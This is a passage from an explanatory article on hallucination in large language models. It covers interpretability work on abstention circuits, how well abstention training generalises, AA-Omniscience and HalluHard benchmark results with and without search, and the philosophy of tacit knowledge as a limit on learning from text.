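To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer, the model's main components. Closing a gate blocks its component's output. An algorithm adjusted the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and abstain on the others. The researchers then pushed all the gates towards closing, and the components whose gates stayed open promoted answering. Separately, they pushed all the gates towards opening, and the components whose gates stayed closed promoted abstention. Together, these two groups typically contain about 5% of all components and make up what the researchers call the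 commit-abstain circuit.

A model processes text through a series of layers, and the components that promote answering tended to be in the earlier ones. Over the first 80% of the layers, the combined effect of the components moved towards answering, even when the model eventually abstained. The components that promote abstention acted mostly in the remaining layers and were often too weak to reverse that effect.

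When the researchers multiplied the output of the components that promote abstention by up to three, the models tried to answer fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but abstained on more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even multiplying the output by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions. By contrast, multiplying the output of the components that promote answering by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

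The components that promote answering also seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer. When the researchers removed them, the models answered more unanswerable questions, and the difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well.

Nguyen and colleagues used this information to train a small network that reads the circuit's components separately, instead of only their total. In 81.4% of cases, the network correctly decided whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the difference in scores. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Like the selector for Qwen3-14B, it shows that a model's internal signals can support better decisions than the model makes by default.

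The study counted a response as a hallucination only when a model tried to answer an unanswerable question. It did not test for wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a private person's birthday, where the model may have no internal sign that its guess is wrong.

### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

Developers cannot train a model on every subject that users will ask about, so it has to learn when to abstain on subjects outside its training. R-Tuning failed badly at this when Wei and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. The model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so its training did not lead it to abstain on many problems it could solve.

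The caution that Llama 3.1 8B learned from this training carried over less well to harder factual questions. On CRAG, 30% of its answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, it answered only about a quarter of the questions, but 66% of those answers were wrong. The reward favored answering only when the chance of being right was at least 50%, so the model would have scored higher on MuSiQue by abstaining on every question.

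The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had the same problem. They applied it without changes to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. At the 85% threshold, it let through answers to 4.3% of the questions, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong, more than twice what the threshold allows. Some of these errors may be due to strict marking, because a check of 75 responses found 19 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting them raised the selector's average score, but it was still below zero.

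Stated confidence also became less reliable on unfamiliar benchmarks. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of three points on that benchmark and an average of 21 points on six others, which was still about half the base model's error. The trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to read the commit-abstain circuit improved decisions by about seven percentage points on two unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 12 on familiar ones.

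In all these cases some of the benefit carried over, but a threshold that was safe on one set of questions was often unsafe on another. A developer would therefore need to test whether a model abstains when it should on each kind of question that matters.

Released models differ widely in how they handle unfamiliar names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and told them they could reply "NA" if they did not know a species. GPT-5-nano treated 0.5% of the invented species as real, and Llama 3.2 3B treated 92% as real. Invented names are probably an easy case, because they do not appear in the training text. A real species that appears there once or twice is harder, since the name may be familiar even when the model has not learned the answer.

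## How far have hallucination rates fallen?

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models. Companies train the most widely used models on far more data and rarely explain how, so outsiders have to judge the results by testing the finished models. Artificial Analysis has published results of such tests since November 2025 through its AA-Omniscience benchmark. In a little over a year, the best accuracy doubled from 39% to 79%, and two models almost stopped guessing when they did not have the answer. However, those two answer fewer questions correctly than the most accurate model, which still guesses often.

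### What the benchmark asks

Jackson and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose. They used a program built on GPT-5 to draft them from authoritative publications, and tested them on models from many companies to check that they were hard enough. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The correct answer is Faulkner County.

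The program also revised or removed unclear questions. Several cases could fit a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, so the program revised it to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

When the benchmark came out, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions), although Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered more questions correctly. The table lists the leading models from then until December 2026.

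| Date | Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49 | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39 | 64% | just above 0 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31 | 48% | 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37 | 86% | 20 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22 | 49% | 33 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24 | 73% | 43 |
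| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19 | 51% | 43 |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8 | 15% | 42 |
| December 2026 (new version) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12 | 57% | 67 |
| December 2026 (new version) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 66% at most | fewer than 5 | 4% | 64 at most |

The hallucination rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the net score. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so the model gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions (79 − 67). It failed to answer 21 of the 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%.

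Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.2 at two lower settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for those settings, so the estimate seems sound.

The upper limit on Gemini's accuracy is inferred from the ranking by net score. Versions of Fable 5.2 took the top three places, and the lowest of them scored 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would have beaten that score by answering more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

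### A change of questions in October 2026

The December scores come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions so easy that they no longer distinguished between current models, and questions it had already made public. It added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*), half as many as the original.

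The change probably did not cause the improvement. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, and the median drop was only 0.6 points. Scores on the new version also rose quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48 when version 1.1 came out in late October, and Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by early December.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model's error rate is the share of questions it fails to answer correctly, multiplied by its hallucination rate. Developers can therefore reduce errors by improving the model's accuracy or making it guess less often.

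Among the most accurate models, wrong answers fell mainly because accuracy improved. GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those (its hallucination rate), or 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 missed 21% and had a hallucination rate of about 57%, or 12 wrong answers per 100. The share of missed questions fell by about two thirds, while the hallucination rate fell by less than a third. GPT-5.5, which came between them, had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers because it answered many more questions correctly.

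Accuracy can improve because developers taught the models more facts or because better reasoning helps the models recall facts they have already stored, and the benchmark does not distinguish between the two. Facts still seem harder for leading models than reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 58% of the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%.

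Google's models improved in a different way, by giving fewer wrong answers while accuracy stayed almost the same. In an April 2026 ranking by Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best net score, 33, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Third place had a net score of 20, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked below that, so it gave at least about 36 wrong answers per 100 questions. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 80% or higher, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

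So Google's newer model gave at least 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, while its accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that it abstained more often when it lacked the answer, rather than having learned more facts. The experiments with rewards for abstaining showed that post-training could produce such a change, but we cannot tell from the scores alone what Google did.

Gemini 4 Argon continued the trend. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that in September the model gave about eight wrong answers per 100 questions, 14 fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also gave five fewer right answers, though it may have known some of these and withheld them. For most purposes, the drop in wrong answers is worth the loss of right ones.

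GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score as Argon in September, with 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, as with a confidence threshold of 75%, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 26.

At a stricter threshold of 90%, even Fable 5.2 would score below zero, which is what it would get by declining every question. Each error would subtract nine points, so its 12 errors would subtract 108 and bring its score to about −29. A model with an accuracy of only 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% would score 32. Models are not told about any such penalty in this benchmark, though, and Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if it were.

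If Fable 5.2 could keep its accuracy and reduce its hallucination rate to 4%, it would give about one wrong answer per 100 questions. That would nearly achieve a low error rate without losing useful answers, at least on these questions. But no model has yet achieved both, and the experiments on abstention suggest that reducing the hallucination rate would also lose some right answers.

### What a hallucination rate of 4% means

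The 4.2% hallucination rate reported for Gemini 4 Carbon is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) incorrectly presents it as the rate at which the model hallucinates on factual questions. If Carbon answered half of the questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 2% of all the questions.

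Voss makes the same mistake with an earlier model, Grok 4.2, saying it hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. In both cases, the misreading makes the model look worse than it is. This would be far more misleading for Fable 5.2, because a reader who took 57% as a share of all questions would think the model got most of them wrong, when it got 79% right.

A model with a hallucination rate of 4% may be right less than 96% of the time. Carbon and Argon failed to answer at least a third of the questions correctly, but in most of those cases they admitted they couldn't answer or gave a partly correct answer.

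The formula can also raise a very accurate model's hallucination rate when the model has become more useful and no less truthful. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every 100 and gave it instead of abstaining. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but it would fail to answer 20 questions correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

Artificial Analysis uses the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score, and the share of missed questions on which a model does not hallucinate counts for 5%. In the example, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy, but the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14. A developer seeking a higher ranking would therefore have a slight reason not to teach Fable 5.2 that answer. Using the error rate instead would avoid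 this problem, because it does not change when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer.

It is also unclear why Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in December. The new questions may explain part of the change, and Google may have updated the model, which only selected users could use in September. Because the cause is uncertain, the fall can't be attributed to training.

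### Do larger models hallucinate less?

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy among open models, whose parameter counts are public. They suggest that size may also explain why Grok 4 led on accuracy at the launch, since Elon Musk had said it had three trillion parameters.

The hallucination rate shows no such pattern. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with only nine billion parameters, beat other models of similar or greater size. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at the launch, at 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%.

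Very small models can have even lower rates. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model of this size cannot store many of the obscure facts in the benchmark, so it must decline most questions. In December, LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, had the third-lowest rate, after the two Gemini models.

This fits the earlier evidence that storing facts takes space, while recognising a gap in a model's knowledge need not. It also means that developers cannot count on larger models to solve the problem, because a larger model has fewer gaps but may still fill them with guesses. Models that do well at other tasks may also guess too often. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' general tests in 2025 but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often.

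### Can models get easy questions right every time?

AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts, and Artificial Analysis runs each question once. By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can answer very easy questions correctly every time. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions.

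The researchers collected social media posts showing new models making basic mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. These involved counting, simple arithmetic, following instructions and reading pictures. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and say how many of the front ones have no steam rising. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

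Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variations. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and they could solve every family with repeated attempts. But when they had to succeed consistently across a family, their scores fell to 80.5–92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

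Small error rates compound when a task requires repeated success. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 92% of the time. For a company that wants to automate thousands of routine steps, the error rate on those steps may matter more than how many difficult questions the model can answer.

However, the exam does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that all five models always answered correctly.

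Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In those cases the model misread information it had been given, unlike when it invents a birthday or a court ruling, so teaching it more facts would not help. Letting it reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

Abstaining could help only if the model could tell when it had misread something. The best models solved every family at least some of the time, so many of their errors were inconsistent. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers might therefore reveal some errors, though not those a model makes every time. Doing so revealed some errors when Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice.

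### Why do tests give such different figures?

A leading model may appear to hallucinate in 4%, 12% or 57% of cases, depending on the test. Some of this variation comes from the formulas, as the figures for Fable 5.2 show. The rest comes from how researchers choose the questions, what they ask the model to do and how they mark the answers.

The choice of questions probably matters most. Few people ask a chatbot about a farm in a 1963 court case, so Fable 5.2 should give wrong answers to far fewer than 12% of ordinary questions. The benchmark may be closer to the everyday work of a lawyer or engineer who needs precise details.

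A single average also hides differences between subjects. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, so the results may be a poor guide to how often models make things up in other languages.

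Companies sometimes test models on cases where something has already gone wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality", and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model performs in cases that users flagged. Such cases help check whether a new model has fixed known problems. But if a developer selects conversations because an older model made errors in them, the older model's error rate on them will be high by design. The new model may look much better partly because it makes its errors in other conversations. A large drop in errors on flagged cases therefore does not imply an equally large drop in ordinary use.

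The number of wrong answers also depends on the instructions given to the model. AA-Omniscience's instructions mention abstaining, and the same model would probably give more wrong answers if they didn't, or if they asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it to always guess.

Researchers also differ in how much text they count as one response. In AA-Omniscience, each response is a single short answer. In a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains one material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. If a model has an error rate of 1% per statement and its errors are independent, about 40% of its 50-statement documents will contain at least one error.

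Strict grading can also count an incomplete answer as a hallucination. One AA-Omniscience question asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, introduced a certain feature. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and the grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect because the question asked for all three parts of the number. Answering "1.5" raises the hallucination rate as much as naming the wrong county in the Arkansas case.

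## How much error remains when the model can look things up?

The models tested on AA-Omniscience had to answer from memory. Many chatbots can search the web or read documents that a user or company supplies. Developers call this retrieval. A program finds relevant text and gives it to the model to read before the model answers.

Retrieval lets a model use facts beyond those it can store. A model with a search tool does not need to have memorised the county in an Arkansas court case, as long as it can find a page that names it. It can also look up events that happened after developers collected its training text.

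For short questions with one well-documented answer, search removes most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, where o4-mini scored about 21% without search. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. But even with search, errors are still common when a model writes longer answers about specialised subjects.

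### Where a search can go wrong

Suppose a country's finance minister resigned yesterday, and someone asks a chatbot who holds the post now. The model has to get four things right:

1. Decide to search. The training text names the old minister, so the model may confidently give that name from memory.
2. Find the right page. The search may lead to a government profile that nobody has updated. The model then gives the old name with a link to an official source.
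3. Read the page correctly. A news article may mention the minister who resigned, a deputy who is filling in and a successor who starts on Monday. The model may name the successor as the current minister.
4. Report it faithfully. The model may correctly name the deputy but add that she used to run the central bank, which is not in the article.

An invented detail next to a genuine link is especially hard to notice, because a reader who opens the article will see that it confirms the name and may not check the rest.

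Chatbots do make these kinds of errors. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some gave old policies or figures as current, and several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can give an outdated figure because it relied on memory or because it found an old page, and the answer alone may not show which.

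### How HalluHard checks claims against their sources

HalluHard measures how often a model makes claims that its citations don't support. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The night before the crime, he said he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model has to say whether a court can hear testimony about that remark.

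A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Each question, including the follow-ups, comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, medicine and research, an automated checker then takes up to five claims from each answer. It searches the web up to five times for evidence on each claim and downloads full pages and PDFs. It uses the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, to decide whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

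Full texts matter because a search engine's short extract may leave out the sentence that settles the question. In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, an answer cites the right paper but wrongly describes SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions must not change over time.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the checker searches the whole answer for software that does not exist. For example, an answer fails if it calls read_jsonl from pandas, a data-analysis library that has no such function.

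HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail or, for programming, the share of whole answers that fail. This differs from the rate in AA-Omniscience. The rate for claims excludes abstentions, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it.

### The results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models from late 2025 both with and without web search. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent:

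| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The press often quotes a figure from the last row. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that the best system, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 30% of cases even with search. The leaderboard's summary also gives about 30% for GPT-5.2 with search, but the detailed results give 38.2%.

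Search helped most in research and medicine, and much less in law, where GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by two points. In programming, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose by three points. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests that search helped.

A 33% rate of unsupported claims is far too high for legal work in which someone checks every citation. If a memo makes ten claims and they fail independently, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 2%. Failures probably cluster in some memos, so more than 2% of memos would have no unsupported claims, but a lawyer would still have to check every memo.

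These results are from February 2026, and models have improved since. Newer models already did better within the study. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking's average rate was 11 points lower than the 64.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5-thinking. The tests with search cover only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fan and colleagues left Gemini out of them because their checker could not open the links it returned, and left out open models because the services they used had no built-in search.

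Models also repeated earlier errors, because they read their own previous answers before writing the next one. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later. In the subjects where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. In programming the rate fell, probably because users' requests tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

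### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often its content did not support the claim. Subtracting the wrong references from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source but went beyond it or misreported it:

| | Wrong or invented source | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
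|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search largely eliminated invented references. But almost half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still cited a real source that did not support them, about the same share as without search. Claude Opus 4.5 halved that share.

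One reason may be that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that sees only a paper's title and summary can cite the paper correctly but may still have to guess the details. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages while GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between them. If the inability to open PDFs is a cause, some of these errors come from the search tool, and further training would not remove them.

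The checker makes mistakes too. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from the research questions. It agreed with them 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. So a reported rate of 30% could be several points too high or too low, but checking errors are very unlikely to explain all of it.

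### Easier subjects and supplied documents

Rates are much lower when the subject is well covered online. OpenAI tested five of its models, including GPT-5-thinking and o3, on three sets of questions that call for long factual answers. With browsing on, average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. Fan and colleagues point out that such tests concentrate on well-documented topics, and that GPT-5 models can reach around 1% on one of them even without browsing. HalluHard was designed to be hard, with half of its research questions based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

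When a user supplies the document, the model no longer has to find the right page or decide whether to search, so any remaining errors come from reading and reporting. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models with 204 questions about figures missing from a long document, to see whether they would invent evidence. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The best models can therefore almost always recognise that a document lacks a particular figure, at least when that is all the test involves.

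A smaller test suggests that instructions make a large difference. *Calling the AI bluff*, from the AI agent marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, used pairs of web pages that differed by one row. One page gave the requested information, such as a product's current price, while the other left it out but kept a tempting substitute, such as "Was $493.00". The right response to the second page was to leave the field empty.

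Sixteen models filled in 70.7% of the fields whose values were missing from the page when the instructions did not tell them to avoid guessing, and 20.2% when the instructions told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 errors in 36 to one. Each model took the test only once, and the pages were designed to induce errors, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary web pages. But the pages were the same under both sets of instructions, so the models must often have been able to tell that the information was missing and filled the field in anyway.

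### What further training can change

That result is encouraging because developers can train a model to do by default what it already does when told. Post-training could reward the model for leaving out details that a document does not contain, much as it can reward declining to answer.

Developers can probably also improve a model's decisions about when to search. Although right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention, it rewards searches that make a right answer more likely. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a search raises the chance of one from 80% to 95%. The average score then rises by 0.15 points if errors carry no penalty, and by 0.6 points if each wrong answer loses three points. Developers who want high scores on tests that allow search therefore have a reason to teach their models to use it.

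The difficult cases are facts that a model has only partly learned. Fan and colleagues tested models without search on invented artworks and research papers, and on real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to make up answers about the real ones, probably because the training text contained some mention of them. A model that searched only when a name was unfamiliar would therefore look up the invented paper and guess about the real one. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained on obscure items considerably more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

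Right-or-wrong grading gives a correct answer full marks even if its citation is useless. To train a model to cite faithfully, a developer would instead have to reward it for each claim that the cited source supports, which requires a checker like HalluHard's. That checker disagrees with people on about one in eight judgments about content, so a model trained against it might learn to write claims that the checker wrongly accepts.

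Fan and colleagues expect errors in detailed, sourced answers to become rarer as models use more computation on each answer and read their sources more thoroughly. They did not train a model to test this, and their results on extra reasoning are mixed. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

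Better searching and reading cannot correct an incorrect source. If the only available page names the old finance minister, a model that reports it faithfully will give a false answer. HalluHard would count that answer as supported, so a model could have a zero hallucination rate on the benchmark and still state falsehoods. Developers can train a model to compare sources, check their dates and point out disagreements, but this will not help if every source repeats the same mistake.

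If no source exists, the model can only abstain or guess. That applies to a private person's unrecorded birthday and to knowledge that many people share but nobody has written down.

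## Why might knowledge that nobody writes down be hard to learn from text?

The text a model learns from may never state a custom that everyone follows, but a careful reader might still work it out, because the custom affects what people do and say, and they write about that all the time. A private person's birthday may also be missing from the text, and it is harder to infer because nothing that strangers write depends on it. This matters for hallucination because people rely on unwritten knowledge whenever they interpret a question or judge an answer. If models cannot learn such knowledge from text, training on more text will not remove the errors that come from lacking it.

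### What people know but do not say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without stating it, and often without being able to state it. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a million, for example, but usually cannot say how. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recall his remark about the Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines that police witnesses used to put together a likeness. The kit helps, but a witness has to compare each drawing with a face they still cannot describe.

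Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier raised a related problem about rules. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to go on in the same way. We expect 10, 12, 14, but *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes a version in which the pupil writes 82, 822, 8222. That pupil has also added a 2 each time, by putting it on the end. The teacher could give another rule to exclude this, but the pupil could misread that rule too. For Wittgenstein, the right continuation depends on a shared practice, in which people use a rule together and correct anyone who departs from it.

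Similarly, the philosopher John Searle (1978) argued in *Literal meaning* that even a literal sentence applies to the world only given assumptions that nobody states. "Cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who ran a lawnmower over the cake would not have done what we asked. A customer who orders a steak does not specify that it should be brought to the table, rather than delivered to the customer's house encased in concrete. Searle used the term "the Background" for what such understanding depends on. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he thought it consisted of skills that cannot be reduced to rules. Background knowledge in the broader sense, meaning whatever speakers take for granted, also includes beliefs.

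Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, applied such ideas to computers. He argued in 1972 that artificial intelligence built on explicit rules would fail, because skilled people depend on practical know-how that the rules leave out. For example, beginning typists follow rules about where the keys are, but experienced typists slow down if they think about those rules.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

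Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone. One wire, the top lead, had to be short, and scientists who copied a working laser gave theirs a short lead without necessarily knowing that it mattered. Thornton objects that if nobody knew this, it was not knowledge of any kind. His objection to the word "knowledge" is fair, but the requirement was still missing from the instructions. More often, Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, someone does know but keeps it secret or does not realise that another person needs to hear it.

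Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula for balancing, a rider who starts to fall should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. No human can use this formula while riding, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might.

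Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist in traffic needs it to know how other road users behave and what they expect. Language is another example. Collins, quoted on the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), writes that no individual decides what counts as our language, which changes as its speakers change. He thinks nobody will be able to make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", although he allows that some genius might find a way.

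Most skills combine all three. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Not everyone agrees that a group can hold knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that people's understanding is entirely social but can be explained without assuming anything collective.

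### From unwritten knowledge to wrong answers

These ideas suggest an argument that further training on text cannot eliminate hallucination:

1. Correct answers often depend on background knowledge.
2. Writers leave much of this knowledge out, because they expect readers to have it.
3. Language models learn from what people write.
4. So models lack much of the background knowledge.
5. They answer anyway, and some of their answers are wrong.

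Suppose someone asks a chatbot which day to bring a birthday cake to the office, and it recommends Friday because everyone will be in a good mood and happy to share it. The answer rests on the correct assumption that colleagues have to be there to eat the cake, but hardly anyone at this office comes in on Fridays. Everybody who works there knows this, so nobody has ever written it down.

The example supports step 1, but many of the hallucinations researchers measure don't come from a lack of background knowledge. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, each was a real date in the right form. The model had background knowledge about birthdays but lacked one fact. The questions in AA-Omniscience come from published sources, so they too cover things that somebody has written down. Even if the rest of the argument is sound, it explains only some hallucinations, and tests of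 short factual questions will mostly fail to detect those.

Step 2 is plausible for any single text. A recipe that calls for two eggs seldom tells the cook to throw away the shells. But a cookbook for young children may, and guides for new immigrants explain customs that local people never mention to one another. Scholars disagree about how much people could write down if they tried. According to Chuma and colleagues, Nonaka and Takeuchi thought that people can express tacit knowledge through metaphors, analogies and models, while Tsoukas thought that they can only display it. Collins's division explains part of the disagreement. Anyone who sees that the length of a wire matters can write it down, but a full account of how to behave in traffic would have to keep changing as drivers' behavior changed.

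Step 3 is only partly true of today's models. The leading ones can also take in pictures, and people compare their answers during post-training. A person can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why, so these comparisons may pass on judgments that nobody has put into words. But the comparisons cover only a small selection of questions, and a rater who had never worked at the office would probably have liked the answer about Friday.

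Step 5 also assumes that a model that lacks knowledge will answer anyway, when it could decline. Post-training has made some models decline much more often. But missing background knowledge is harder to notice than a missing fact. Fan and colleagues found that an unfamiliar name often leads a model to abstain, but the question about the cake contains nothing unfamiliar. The scientists copying the laser had the same difficulty, since they would have had to suspect that the top lead mattered before they could ask about it. Developers could still train a model to ask how many people come in on each day before it gives advice, or to say that its advice depends on this.

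### Is unstated knowledge unlearnable?

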